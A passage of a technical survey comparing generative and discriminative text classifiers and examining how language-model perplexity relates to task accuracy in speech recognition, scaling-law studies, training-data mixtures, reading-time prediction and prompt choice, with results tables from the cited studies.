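The discriminative LSTM learned to choose the newest label every time. Its accuracy was 20 per cent on five labels and 10 per cent on ten, which a classifier would get by always giving the same answer. Trying different learning rates and freezing parts of the network did not prevent this. Using a separate LSTM for each label avoided the problem, because the earlier LSTMs stayed unchanged when a new label was added.

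The researchers first trained the shared LSTM on all the texts, without their labels, then froze it and learned only two lists of numbers for each new label. Its training therefore included texts from categories that were introduced later, and a developer often would not have such texts in advance.

In a harder test, the classifiers had no labelled examples of one category, only a publicly available word vector representing the meaning of its name, such as "sports". The discriminative LSTM never assigned a text to the missing category. The generative one rarely did but was usually right, so the researchers added the texts it had assigned to that category to the training data and trained it again. On AG News, it then identified between 54 and 83 per cent of the missing category's texts, and 85 to 96 per cent of the texts it assigned to the category belonged there. It did much worse on Yahoo's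 questions, identifying 53 per cent of those about sports and less than 1 per cent of those about health.

Epshteyn and DeJong (2006), in *Generative Prior Knowledge for Discriminative Classification*, had found a similar advantage with linear classifiers for posts to online discussion groups. They trained a classifier on one task, such as separating posts about atheism from posts about guns, then tested it on another, such as separating atheism from the Middle East. The classifier saw no examples of the new task and had to rely on WordNet, a database of how English words relate to one another. The generative classifier assumed that words equally distant from a group's name in WordNet would be equally common in that group's posts. On all three tasks, it beat a discriminative classifier that used the same distances to adjust its weights.

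Generative classifiers can also help detect that a new category is needed. Adding up P(x | y) × P(y) over all the labels gives P(x), the probability of the text itself. When Yogatama and colleagues left one AG News category out of training, its texts tended to have a lower P(x) than texts from the other categories. A discriminative classifier would need a separate language model to estimate P(x).

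### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature that correlates with a label in the training data without being the reason for the label. For instance, a classifier of online comments might learn that a mention of a particular group of people makes a comment more likely to be toxic. It would then do well on data similar to its training data but badly on comments where the correlation doesn't hold.

Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, compared generative and discriminative classifiers on CivilComments, a collection of comments labelled as toxic or not. They trained all the models from scratch and measured accuracy on ordinary test data and on the group of comments where each classifier did worst.

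| Classifier | Ordinary test data | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder | 90.6 | 53.3 |
| Encoder, equal numbers of examples per label | 90.1 | 58.1 |
| Label-last Transformer, trained on the label only | 91.4 | 35.7 |
| Label-last Transformer, trained on the label and the text | 91.7 | 35.4 |
| Label-first Transformer (generative) | 79.8 | 61.4 |

The last three rows use the same network with the same number of parameters, so the difference comes from the training objective. Learning to predict the text did not help the label-last model, which suggests that the benefit comes from predicting the text given the label.

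Li and colleagues attribute the difference to how each classifier trains once it has learned a shortcut that works. The discriminative classifier soon labels most training comments correctly with high confidence, so its loss on them is close to zero and they stop influencing the training. The generative classifier can always predict the words a little better, so it keeps learning from every comment. Measurements during training agreed with this, as the influence of comments that fit the shortcut quickly vanished for the discriminative model but stayed roughly level for the generative one.

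Compared with the encoder trained on equal numbers of examples, the generative classifier scored 3.3 points higher on the worst group but 10.3 points lower on ordinary data, so it is not the obvious choice for this task. Generative classifiers did better on four image benchmarks, with the best accuracy on shifted data or the worst group on all four and the best accuracy on ordinary data on three.

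Li's team also built artificial data with a genuine feature, a shortcut that agreed with the label 90 per cent of the time, and many irrelevant features. A linear generative classifier gave the shortcut almost no weight after 16 examples, whereas logistic regression relied on the shortcut until it had been trained on thousands. But when the genuine feature became noisier, the generative classifier did worse than logistic regression on both ordinary and shifted data. It gives the most weight to the features that agree with the label most consistently, which helps only if those are the genuine ones. Kasa and others have since shown, in another 2026 paper, that fully generative text classifiers can still rely on shortcuts.

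### Noise and reduced precision

Resistance to shortcuts does not imply resistance to damaged text. The Amazon team deleted tokens at random from the test texts, or replaced them with random ones, and recorded how much damage it took to lower the weighted F1 by 10 per cent. For the 12-layer models trained on all the data, the averages over the nine collections were:

| Classifier | Tokens deleted | Tokens replaced |
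|---|---|---|
| Encoder | 51.1% | 32.2% |
| Label-first | 37.8% | 28.9% |
| Label-last | 46.7% | 22.2% |
| Masked-word | 34.4% | 31.1% |
| Diffusion | 54.4% | 35.6% |

The diffusion model was the most robust, probably because it is trained to repair damaged text. The label-first model, the same type that had been resistant to shortcuts on CivilComments, was less robust than the encoder to both kinds of damage. Random replacements hurt the label-last model most, perhaps because it processes the wrong tokens before it predicts the label. With 6 layers, the encoder narrowly beat the diffusion model on replaced tokens, so the ranking depends somewhat on size.

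Generative classifiers can also be more sensitive to compression, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits so that it can run on small devices such as phones. *Post-Training Quantization of Generative and Discriminative LSTM Text Classifiers* reports that discriminative LSTMs stayed robust when reduced from 8 bits to as few as 3, while generative ones were more easily affected by the number of bits and by noise in the input. The compression method uses a small sample of texts to choose the range of numbers to store, and the generative classifiers lost accuracy at low bit counts when the sample's labels were unbalanced.

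Kasa and colleagues found a similar difference in Transformers with a much milder reduction in numerical precision. Switching from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers changed about 1 per cent of the labels from a fully generative GPT-2 classifier and none from the encoder BERT. This may be because a generative classifier adds up the log-probabilities of every token in the text, and the totals for two labels can be so close that small rounding errors change which is higher.

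### Calibration and ordered labels

In the Amazon study, the encoder's probabilities were well calibrated at every training size on a collection of film reviews with five grades from very negative to very positive. The masked-word model needed a lot of data to be as well calibrated. With few examples, the label-first model was better calibrated than the label-last model on seven of the nine collections. The team could not compute calibration for its diffusion model because the version it used gives a label without a usable probability.

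Calibration stayed the same or got worse as the models grew, even when their classifications improved. A developer who needs reliable probabilities should therefore not choose a classifier on accuracy or F1 alone. The team recommend the label-first model when reliable probabilities matter and there are few labelled examples, although the diffusion model often had a higher F1 at 6 layers.

When labels have an order, accuracy treats all mistakes alike, even though calling a very positive review "positive" is a smaller mistake than calling it "very negative". The team therefore measured the average distance between the predicted and correct grades. They also checked whether the probabilities rose to a single peak, since a classifier that gives high probabilities to both "very positive" and "very negative" has probably not learned the scale. The encoder and the masked-word model had a single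 peak on more than 80 per cent of the reviews, and with plenty of data their average distances were small. These scores improved a lot from 1 layer to 6 and hardly at all from 6 to 12.

### Training and running costs

Generative classifiers take longer to train. Yogatama's team needed about 2 hours to train good generative LSTMs on their smallest dataset and 2 days on their largest, compared with 20 minutes and 6 hours for discriminative LSTMs. Most of the extra work comes from calculating a probability for every word in the vocabulary at each position in the text. For a review of 100 tokens, a vocabulary of 50,000 and two labels, a fully generative classifier calculates 10 million output scores, while a discriminative one calculates two.

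The gap was smaller with Transformers. On eight GPUs, the 12-layer encoder took 2 to 5 hours to train on a full collection, the diffusion model 5 to 12 hours, and the other three models 5 to 10 hours.

A fully generative classifier also needs more computing, because it scores the text once for every label. Running the labels in parallel shortens the wait but does not reduce the computing. The extra computing is small for two labels but large for hundreds. Label-last and masked-word models avoid it by predicting the label in one pass, but Li's results suggest that the label-last design loses the resistance to shortcuts. Li and colleagues consider the computing needed to run generative classifiers impractically high at present, especially for diffusion models. The Amazon team recommend the encoder when answers have to be fast.

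Another possible drawback is weaker privacy. According to a 2026 paper by Makroo and others, which Kasa and colleagues cite, a classifier that models the text can make it easier for an attacker to tell whether a particular text was in its training data.

### Identifying authors by perplexity

All the neural classifiers so far in this section were trained largely from scratch. A comparison using pretrained models comes from authorship attribution, the task of deciding which of several known writers wrote a text. Each candidate author is a label, so a generative classifier needs a language model for each author. It assigns the disputed text to the author whose model has the lowest perplexity on it, and researchers score it on how often it is correct.

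*Authorship Attribution Using a Neural Network Language Model* (2016) applied the idea before large language models existed, using a small neural model for each of 16 courses that looked back only a few words. These models had an average perplexity of 67.3 ± 2.4, against 69.0 ± 2.4 for models based on counts. The two kinds of model predicted text about equally well but made different mistakes. The neural models more often confused two courses taught by the same instructor, which suggests that they relied more on the author than on the topic.

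Huang, Murakami and Grieve (2025), in *Attributing authorship via the perplexity of authorial language models*, started from the smallest version of GPT-2 and trained a separate copy on each author's known writing. Their method needs as many copies as there are authors, and each copy has to score the disputed text. They tested it on blogs, two collections of news articles and film reviews, with 13 to 62 candidate authors. The figures are average accuracies per author, in per cent:

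| Method | Blogs50 | CCAT50 (news) | Guardian (news) | IMDB62 (films) | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One GPT-2 per author | 83.6 | 74.9 | 94.5 | 99.5 | 88.1 |
| Classifier based on short sequences | 72.3 | 76.7 | 100.0 | 98.8 | 87.0 |
| Compression model | 72.2 | 69.4 | 86.3 | 95.9 | 81.0 |
| BERT with a classification layer | 75.0 | 65.7 | 84.2 | 98.8 | 80.9 |
| BERT with a separate part per author | 69.3 | 63.4 | 66.6 | 90.4 | 72.4 |

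The generative method beat BERT with a classification layer, a standard discriminative classifier, on all four collections. Its lead was 10.3 points on the Guardian articles (34 texts per author), 9.2 on CCAT50 (100 per author) and 8.6 on the blogs (about 1,300 per author). This fits the pattern that generative classifiers do best when labelled data are scarce. The evidence is weak, though, because GPT-2 and BERT differ in more than their training objective and the collections differ in more than size. On both news collections, the much simpler classifier based on short sequences beat both methods.

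The last method in the table is an earlier attempt to use language models for this task. *The Topic Confusion Task* (2021) describes a version in which each author's model had its own output layer. Some of these layers gave lower perplexities than others whatever the text, so the researchers first adjusted each model's score by its average perplexity on a separate set of texts. Without such a correction, the method would attribute other authors' texts to an author whose model gave low perplexities on all texts. Huang and colleagues compare perplexities directly, and all their models start from the same copy of GPT-2.

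Huang's team also examined which tokens affected the result. Most made no difference, because every author's model predicted them equally well. In "refuses to", for example, "to" is likely whoever is writing, but "refuses" was more typical of one blogger than of the others. When the researchers calculated perplexity on one class of word at a time, punctuation identified authors best, followed by nouns, but using all the tokens worked better than using any single class. The result for nouns is surprising because specialists have long preferred words such as "the" and "of", which depend less on the subject.

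Some of the information in the nouns may come from the subject of the text. A blogger who often writes about the same subjects is easy to recognise by them, and random splits put texts on those subjects into both the training and the test data. The film reviews control for this best, since all the authors write about films, and the method scored 99.5 per cent on them. But all the other methods also scored above 90 per cent, so the reviews are little help in choosing between methods. Accuracy also varied greatly between authors. On CCAT50, the method identified several journalists every time and another only 14 per cent of the time.

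## Experiments that train models and measure both scores

When researchers train a series of language models that differ only in size or amount of training, models with lower perplexity nearly always have better average results on tasks. The correlation is weaker for individual tasks, and it can disappear when the models differ in design or training data.

### Speech recognition

Speech researchers could test the link between perplexity and task accuracy early on, because they could swap different language models into the same recogniser. They score a recogniser by its word error rate, which is the number of words it gets wrong, leaves out or inserts, divided by the number of words spoken.

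Language Log's *High-entropy speech recognition, automatic and otherwise* describes an experiment by Lee and Chen in which only the language model changed. With a model that looked back one word, perplexity was 110 and the word error rate was 7.4 per cent. With one that looked back two words, perplexity was 58 and the error rate 5.1 per cent. Klakow and Peters proposed in 2002 that the two scores are related by a power law:

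word error rate = b × perplexityᵃ

Here a and b are constants fitted to the data, and the formula gives a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes. Lee and Chen's figures would make a equal to 0.58, so halving perplexity would remove about a third of the errors. Their two results only illustrate the formula, because any two results fit some power law. Klakow and Peters tested the formula, taking the uncertainty of each measurement into account, and found no evidence to reject it. Their result is weaker than a confirmation, since noisy measurements could hide small departures from the line.

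Other researchers found that the link holds only among similar models. In 1998, Chen, Beeferman and Rosenfeld built more than thirty language models. Perplexity tracked word error rate very well among n-gram models, which predict each word from the previous few, as long as their training text was of the same kind as the test. It tracked error rate much less well when they included other types of model. Ito, Kohda and Ostendorf (1999), in *A New Metric for Stochastic Language Model Evaluation*, also describe a good correlation for simple n-gram models on newspaper text and a poor one for more complicated models. Clarkson and Robinson (1999), in *Towards Improved Language Model Evaluation Measures*, called the weak correlation a major problem for language model developers.

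In 1997, Iyer, Ostendorf and Meteer found that perplexity was often a poor guide to whether adding newspaper and broadcast text to a language model's training data helped in recognising telephone conversations. They attributed this to perplexity ignoring both how similar words sound and the mistakes a recogniser makes in searching for the best sentence. Jelinek's group had acknowledged the first weakness twenty years earlier. Mixing sources sometimes improved both scores, though. In *Hub4 language modeling using domain interpolation and data*, Weng, Stolcke and Sankar combined a model of broadcast news with models of business news and telephone conversations, which lowered perplexity by 20 per cent and word error rate by 1.8 per cent.

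According to *Acoustic Sensitive Language Model Perplexity for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2006), the main reason for the poor correlation is probably that perplexity measures how well a model predicts correct text, whereas a recogniser needs the model to choose between the alternatives that the sounds suggest. Suppose someone says "too", which sounds exactly like "two":

| | Probability of "too" | Probability of "two" | Recogniser writes |
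|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.02 | 0.01 | too |
| Model B | 0.05 | 0.08 | two |

Model B gives the correct word 2.5 times as much probability, so it has the lower perplexity, but it makes the recogniser choose the wrong word. Generative classifiers can fail in the same way, as in the earlier example of the 20-token review.

Ito's team therefore proposed a score based on the difference between the probability of the actual word in the test text and the probability of the most likely word in that position. This score correlated better with recognition accuracy than perplexity did. Clarkson and Robinson also developed measures that correlated better with word error rate and were still easy to compute without a recogniser. Chen, Beeferman and Rosenfeld tried several measures, including one that simulated a recogniser's mistakes. The measures did better than perplexity on their full, varied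 set of models, but the researchers concluded that none was accurate enough to evaluate language models for speech recognition effectively.

These experiments used recognisers with a separate language model. Zeineldeen, Zeyer and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Relation Between Language Model Perplexity and ASR Word Error Rate*, point out that modern end-to-end recognisers, which turn sound into text with a single neural network, learn a good deal about which words follow which. People often run them without a separate language model. If one is added, its perplexity measures only part of what the whole system has learned about language, so the earlier straight-line relation between perplexity and word error rate may not apply.

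### Model size and amount of training

A scaling law is a formula that predicts a large model's score from the scores of smaller ones. Most scaling laws predict log-perplexity, but developers also want to predict task results before they pay for a large training run.

Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, trained 104 Transformers with between 11 million and 6.9 billion parameters. Each learned from one of three text collections, called C4, RedPajama and RefinedWeb, and all used the same tokenizer. The researchers measured perplexity on held-out text from C4, and the average error (the share of wrong answers) on 17 tasks such as answering science questions and choosing sensible endings for stories. They found that the average error followed the formula

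average error = ε − k × perplexity^(−γ)

where ε, k and γ are constants fitted to the data. Under this formula, a given fall in perplexity is worth more when perplexity is already low. If ε were 0.9, k were 4 and γ were 1, lowering perplexity from 16 to 12 would reduce the error from 65 to 57 per cent, and lowering it from 12 to 8 would reduce it to 40 per cent.

Gadre and colleagues fitted the constants on six models and used them to predict the results of a model with 6.9 billion parameters, which took 20 times as much computing to train as the six together. The table shows how far each prediction was from the true error, as a percentage of the true error. For example, if a model got 30 per cent of questions wrong, a difference of 80 per cent would mean a prediction of 6 or 54 per cent.

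| Training data | ARC-Easy | LAMBADA | OpenBookQA | HellaSwag | Average of 17 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 29.0 | 15.0 | 16.8 | 79.6 | 0.14 |
| RedPajama | 5.2 | 14.4 | 8.4 | 25.7 | 0.05 |
| RefinedWeb | 26.1 | 16.6 | 1.9 | 82.0 | 2.94 |

The average is much easier to predict than any of the four single tasks, presumably because predictions that are too high offset others that are too low. But the averages are precise partly by luck. When the researchers left the largest of the six models out of the fit, the prediction error for RedPajama rose from 0.05 to 10.64 per cent. Log-perplexity was easier to predict. The small models for it took about 100 hours on one processor, a tenth of the time needed to predict task error, and the prediction was within 0.7 per cent.

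A special case of the formula also explains how a task score can jump while perplexity falls smoothly. If a model must match an ℓ-token answer exactly, its accuracy is roughly perplexity^(−ℓ), with perplexity measured on the answer. For a five-token answer, a perplexity of 2 gives an accuracy of 3 per cent, 1.2 gives 40 per cent and 1.05 gives 78 per cent.

#### Predicting single tasks from small models

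Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, tried to predict the accuracy of two large models on individual tasks. They trained a "ladder" of 16 small models, in four sizes from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, with four amounts of text for each size. The ladder took about 1 per cent of the computing used for the two target models, which had 7 and 13 billion parameters and were trained on about 4 and 5 trillion tokens respectively.

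The prediction has two steps. The first uses a model's size and amount of training text to predict its task loss, the bits per byte it needs for the correct answers to a task's questions. The second turns the task loss into accuracy with an S-shaped curve, because weak models start near guessing level and strong ones approach 100 per cent. Bhagia and colleagues also tried ordinary log-perplexity on general text in place of the task loss. It suited some tasks, but the task loss worked better on MMLU and HellaSwag, two of the most widely used tests. These are the predicted and actual accuracies, in per cent:

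| Task | 7 billion: predicted | Actual | 13 billion: predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 48.4 | 49.0 | 51.3 | 51.6 |
| HellaSwag | 82.5 | 81.3 | 85.3 | 83.2 |
| PIQA | 81.2 | 82.0 | 82.1 | 83.0 |
| Social IQa | 58.7 | 59.9 | 59.9 | 61.6 |
| CommonsenseQA | 75.7 | 72.6 | 77.6 | 74.1 |
| OpenBookQA | 44.2 | 49.4 | 44.9 | 48.6 |
| ARC-Easy | 76.6 | 84.6 | 77.2 | 87.2 |
| ARC-Challenge | 51.5 | 61.9 | 52.7 | 63.8 |

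The predictions for the first four tasks were within about 2 points. Those for the other four were off by 6.9 points on average, a large error given that the two target models differ by at most 2.6 points on any task. On both ARC tests, the errors of the two steps added up, because the first step predicted too high a task loss and the second predicted too low an accuracy for a given loss. Accuracy on these tests also varied more between successive saved copies of the same model. OpenBookQA has only 500 questions, so its accuracies have a standard error of about 2 points, and the larger model scored slightly lower than the smaller one.

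The first step fitted the small models' task losses to within 1.2 per cent on every task, but its predictions for the target models were off by 5.2 and 6.6 per cent on average. The eight tasks also exclude two that Bhagia and colleagues had dropped because accuracy on them did not rise steadily as the small models grew.

#### Predicting accuracy without perplexity

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, argue that it is better to leave the loss out and predict accuracy directly from computing. They ran 130 experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters, trained on up to 350 billion tokens of web text, code and mathematics. With the ratio of tokens to parameters held at 20, accuracy followed the formula

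−ln(accuracy) = A / Cᵅ

where C is the amount of computing used in training, and A and α are constants for each benchmark. On multiple-choice tests, they first rescaled accuracy so that guessing counts as zero. If α were 0.3, ten times as much computing would halve −ln(accuracy), which is the same as taking the square root of the accuracy. A model with 50 per cent would rise to 71 per cent, then 84 per cent with another tenfold increase, then 92 per cent.

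The usual scaling law for log-perplexity has the same form, plus a constant for the entropy of the text. Krajewski and colleagues omitted the constant because accuracy can in principle reach 100 per cent, but they also give a version with a lower maximum accuracy for benchmarks whose answer keys contain mistakes.

They fitted the formula to smaller runs and tested it on runs with up to 6.7 times as much computing. Across 12 benchmarks, the predictions were off by 2.0 points on average, with errors ranging from 0.5 points on a set of science questions to 5.6 on school mathematics problems. In a comparison with two-step methods that predict the loss first, the formula was off by 1.5 points on average and the two-step methods by 4.4 and 4.7.

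Perplexity was closely linked to accuracy in these experiments. A curve relating evaluation loss to accuracy explained more than 95 per cent of the variation in benchmark scores. But any error in predicting the loss carried over into the prediction of accuracy and grew larger.

Bhagia and colleagues had reached the opposite conclusion about the two methods, at least for MMLU and HellaSwag. This may be partly because their target models took roughly 80 and 200 times as much computing as the largest model in their ladder, whereas Krajewski and colleagues tested a factor of only 6.7. The 2-point average therefore doesn't show that the direct formula would have done better on Bhagia's targets.

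### Why single multiple-choice tasks are erratic

Even if a model's probability for the correct answer rises steadily, its accuracy may not, because accuracy also depends on the wrong answers. Suppose that three models of increasing size answer the same four-option question:

| | Correct option | Strongest wrong option | Other two together | Loss on the correct option | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
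| Small | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 3.9 nats | Right |
| Medium | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 3.0 nats | Wrong |
| Large | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 2.3 nats | Right |

The loss on the correct option falls at every step, but the medium model gets the question wrong because a plausible wrong option gained probability faster than the right one.

Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, measured how often this matters. They ran five families of models, including copies saved at different points in training, on 12 multiple-choice benchmarks. For every question, they calculated how closely the models' scores followed the amount of computing used to train them, at each stage of turning a probability into an accuracy.

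On about 90 per cent of the questions in ARC-Challenge, the harder set of school science questions, the probability that models assigned to the correct answer had a rank correlation above 0.75 with the computing used to train them. That share fell to 40 per cent when Schaeffer and colleagues divided the probability by the total probability of the listed options, and it fell further when they scored answers only as right or wrong. They found a similar pattern on the other benchmarks.

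Schaeffer and colleagues found that the Brier score did not restore the regularity, though some researchers had hoped a graded score would. The Brier score squares the gap between each option's probability and its ideal value, 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others, so it also depends on how the model divides probability among the wrong options. Predicting it accurately would require a scaling law for the wrong options too, which they think may be possible.

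These correlations are for single questions, so they overstate how erratic accuracy is on a whole benchmark. Even a question that changes from wrong to right once and stays right cannot have a perfect rank correlation with computing. Averaging over thousands of questions evens out many of these jumps, which helps explain why Krajewski's team could still fit smooth curves to benchmark accuracy.

### Two studies that seem to disagree

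Krajewski and colleagues present their results as a challenge to the view that task scaling is noisy and unreliable. They are responding partly to *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), in which Lourie, Hu and Cho reanalysed existing data, including the results of Gadre's models on 46 tasks. After a standard mathematical transformation, task performance was linearly related to pretraining loss in only 39 per cent of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to the experiment could also alter the trend completely.

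Lourie's team tested whether loss predicts task performance, while Krajewski's team mainly tested whether the amount of computing does. Gadre's models were trained on three text collections, whereas Krajewski's team fitted each set of curves to models trained on a single mixture. The most important difference between the studies may be the choice of tasks. Krajewski's 12 benchmarks are popular ones, and the team fitted the curves only to runs that beat guessing by at least 5 points. Gadre's 46 tasks include many that small models could not do at all, so Gadre and colleagues kept only 17 for their main analysis.

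Krajewski and colleagues accept most of the conditions that Lourie's results imply. Tasks that mix easy and hard questions, or that require several correct steps, can improve in jumps. Predictions become reliable only above an amount of computing that differs from task to task. The data mixture also matters. When they trained models on C4 alone, the curves for general questions still fitted, but results on code and mathematics stayed near guessing level.

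The studies are compatible on the main facts, and a developer who trains with one recipe can often predict results on familiar benchmarks. The remaining disagreement is about how much weight to give this. Someone with a new benchmark cannot know beforehand whether its results will be predictable, and Krajewski and colleagues report average errors but give no error range for individual predictions.

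### Training data

Perplexity is a much less reliable guide to task accuracy when the models were trained on different text. In *On the Effect of Pretraining Corpora on In-context Learning*, Shin, Lee and colleagues (2022) trained Korean language models with 1.3 billion parameters on different parts of one large collection. They used the same vocabulary throughout and measured every model's perplexity on the same 70,000 held-out examples, 10,000 from each of seven sources. They then tested how well the models could do a task when given a few worked examples in the prompt, without further training.

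The table shows ten of the models, ordered by perplexity. The last two columns give the percentage of film reviews each model classified correctly and the percentage of reading questions it answered exactly. Always choosing the more common label would classify 50.4 per cent of the film reviews correctly.

| Training text | Billions of tokens | Perplexity | Film reviews | Exact answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
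| All sources | 150 | 120.0 | 84.6 | 56.2 |
| Blogs | 150 | 152.4 | 83.5 | 50.7 |
| Online communities and news | 150 | 154.2 | 54.2 | 9.0 |
| Question site and encyclopedias | 28.7 | 164.7 | 59.2 | 42.1 |
| Online communities | 82.5 | 170.9 | 57.8 | 3.1 |
| Question site | 27.0 | 187.8 | 54.7 | 4.9 |
| Comments | 40.7 | 225.4 | 79.8 | 14.7 |
| Five public collections | 5.9 | 226.0 | 69.9 | 30.2 |
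| News | 73.1 | 234.8 | 50.7 | 0.1 |
| Encyclopedias | 1.7 | 549.4 | 53.8 | 0.7 |

The model with the best perplexity did well on the tasks and the one with the worst did badly, but perplexity and results were only weakly related among the models in between. The model trained on blogs and the one trained on online communities and news had almost the same perplexity, yet the blog model answered 50.7 per cent of the questions exactly and the other 9.0 per cent. Among the five single-source models between blogs and encyclopedias, the rank correlation between perplexity and exact answers is zero. The model trained on comments classified film reviews far better than the one trained on online communities, despite a much higher perplexity.

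The two scores did agree within a single training run, where the model trained on all sources improved on the tasks as its perplexity fell. The disagreement therefore came from differences in the training text, which varied in amount as well as source. The amount of text alone could have a large effect. Halving the blog text from 54 to 27 billion tokens raised perplexity only from 155.7 to 165.6 but cut exact answers from 49.1 to 10.9 per cent.

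One reason for the poor match is that a model gets a lower perplexity on a mixed test set if it has trained on each kind of text in it. The news model had a perplexity of 60 on news and 1,543 on comments, so its bad average mostly reflects its unfamiliarity with comments and is a poor measure of whether it can follow worked examples. Shin and colleagues suggest that a model learns this ability from varied text, because predicting the next word in different kinds of writing is like practising many different tasks. This would explain why training on the question site and the encyclopedias together produced a useful model, though training on either alone did not.

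The link was somewhat closer when the prompt contained no examples, and the gaps in results shrank when the researchers fine-tuned the models before testing them.

#### A positive correlation from small models

Developers have to decide how much of each kind of text to train on, and many methods choose the mixture that gives the lowest average perplexity. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aioli*, compared seven ways of setting the mixture, including their own method and using equal amounts of each source. The sources were scientific papers, books, two collections of web pages, computer code, a question forum and Wikipedia. For each method, the researchers trained three models of 160 million parameters and tested them on eight tasks.

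The correlation between perplexity and average accuracy was 0.529, so lower perplexity tended to go with lower accuracy. The mixture with the best average accuracy, 33.3 per cent, also had the highest perplexity, 28.1, compared with 26.4 for a mixture with equal amounts of each source. It left out three of the sources, including books and code. This raised its perplexity on those sources, but the researchers suggest that the tasks did not need them.

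This is weak evidence against perplexity, because the models could barely do the tasks. On HellaSwag, which has four options, all seven mixtures scored between 26.1 and 26.4 per cent, hardly better than guessing. Most of the spread in the averages came from BoolQ's yes-or-no questions, where accuracy ranged from 39.4 to 60.8 per cent. On those questions, models this weak probably differed mainly in how often they answered "yes". The published averages for each method give a correlation of 0.78 when BoolQ is included and only 0.12 when it is left out.

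#### Predicting one loss from another

Differences in training data do not make perplexity unpredictable. Brandfonbrener and colleagues showed in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction* (2024) that the log-perplexity on one text collection can be calculated from that on another. The relationship follows from ordinary scaling laws. Suppose that a series of models has losses L₁ and L₂ on two collections, and that each loss approaches its own minimum, E₁ or E₂, as computing C grows:

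L₁ − E₁ = λ₁ × C^(−η₁) and L₂ − E₂ = λ₂ × C^(−η₂)

Solving the second equation for C and putting the result into the first gives

L₁ − E₁ = K × (L₂ − E₂)^κ

where κ is η₁/η₂ and K is another constant. A developer can fit the constants on small models and then predict one loss from the other for a larger model. Brandfonbrener and colleagues found that this worked at 20 times the largest amount of computing used for fitting. It also worked between models trained on different data, when they paired models that had used the same amount of computing.

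When models differ only in size or training time, the choice of held-out text has little effect on which one looks better, because all the losses fall together. But the constants that relate one loss to another depend on the training collection. Two models with the same loss on general web text can have different losses on code if one was trained on more code. Gadre and colleagues found that their scaling laws for models trained on English web text often failed to predict the loss on code, although they worked surprisingly well for German. Even when a formula can convert one loss into another, the harder step of predicting accuracy from loss remains.

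### Human reading times

Lower perplexity helps only up to a point when psycholinguists, who study how the mind processes language, use a language model to predict how long people spend reading each word. People read unexpected words more slowly, so they base the prediction on the model's surprisal for each word. Psycholinguists record reading times with an eye tracker, or by having people press a button to reveal each word. They then fit a statistical model to the times, using features such as word length, and measure how much the fit improves when they add surprisal.

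Goodkind and Bicknell reported in 2018 that language models' predictions of human reading times improved linearly with model quality, from n-gram models to LSTMs. Later studies with larger Transformers found the opposite. To explain the conflict, Oh and Schuler's *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best with About Two Billion Training Tokens* (2023) compared models that varied systematically in size and amount of training text.

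Most of the ordinary-sized models predicted reading times best after about 2 billion tokens of training. With more training, their perplexity kept falling, but their surprisals matched human reading less and less well. Oh and Schuler also trained a set of smaller models. Among these, larger models predicted reading times better up to a certain size, beyond which lower perplexity went with a worse fit. Together, the two findings can explain the earlier conflict, since n-gram models and small LSTMs were still in the range where lower perplexity came with a better fit.

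The likely cause is that training gives the models more information than readers have. Someone who read for two hours a day at 250 words a minute would need more than a century to get through 2 billion tokens, and current models train on thousands of times as much. Oh and Schuler found that larger models underestimate reading times for names in particular. A model trained on text that repeats a person's full name many times gives the surname a high probability after the first name, while a reader who has never heard of the person slows down.

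## Experiments on finished models: prompts, fine-tuning and compression

Researchers can also test perplexity without training a model from scratch, by changing a finished model's prompt, fine-tuning the model or compressing it. In these experiments, perplexity is a good guide to which base models will do best after the same preparation for a task, but a poor guide to which abilities a model has lost through compression.

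### Prompts

The wording of a prompt can greatly affect a model's accuracy. OPT-175B, a model with 175 billion parameters, sorted 40.9 per cent of news articles into the right topic with the prompt "What is this piece of news regarding?" and 71.2 per cent with "What is the most accurate label for this news article?" Gonen, Iyer and colleagues (*Demystifying Prompts in Language Models via Perplexity Estimation*, 2022) suggested that a model does better with wording that appeared often in its training text. Only 9 of their 108 prompts for the news task occurred word for word in OPT's training text, so they could not check this directly. They used the prompt's perplexity instead, since familiar wording should be easier to predict.

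For each task, they wrote between 4 and 13 prompts and expanded these to roughly 100 to 180 by having GPT-3 paraphrase them and by translating them into other languages and back. They combined each prompt with 1,000 inputs, such as news articles, and averaged the perplexity of the combined texts, without the answers. The table shows the correlation between perplexity and accuracy across the prompts for each task. A negative number means that prompts with lower perplexity tended to work better.

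| Task | OPT-175B | Bloom-176B |
|---|---|---|
| News topics (AG News) | −0.77 | −0.44 |
| Encyclopedia topics (DBpedia) | −0.51 | −0.35 |
| Emotions | −0.30 | −0.48 |
| News topics (Newspop) | −0.20 | −0.59 |
| Grammatical or not | −0.04 | −0.25 |
| Film reviews | +0.14 | −0.08 |
| Offensive tweets | +0.18 | −0.20 |

The link between a prompt's perplexity and its accuracy is strong for some tasks and absent for others, notably film reviews. It was more consistent in single-word translation, where OPT's correlations were between −0.44 and −0.48 for all nine languages. Choosing the prompts with the lowest perplexity raised accuracy by an average of 1.8 points with OPT and 2.3 points with Bloom. These gains are small compared with the 30-point gap between the two news prompts, but the method needs no labelled examples.

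In *What Makes Pre-trained Language Models Better Zero-shot Learners?*, Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2022) tested the same idea on Chinese sentiment analysis. They used RoBERTa, a model that fills in masked words, and calculated perplexity by having it predict each token from the words on both sides. The model classified each review by choosing a word to complete a short phrase, such as "very" or "not" before "pleased". Each cell below gives the perplexity, then the accuracy. Guessing would score 50 per cent.

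| Reviews or comments | very/not pleased | extremely/less pleased | very/not good | yellow/green black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
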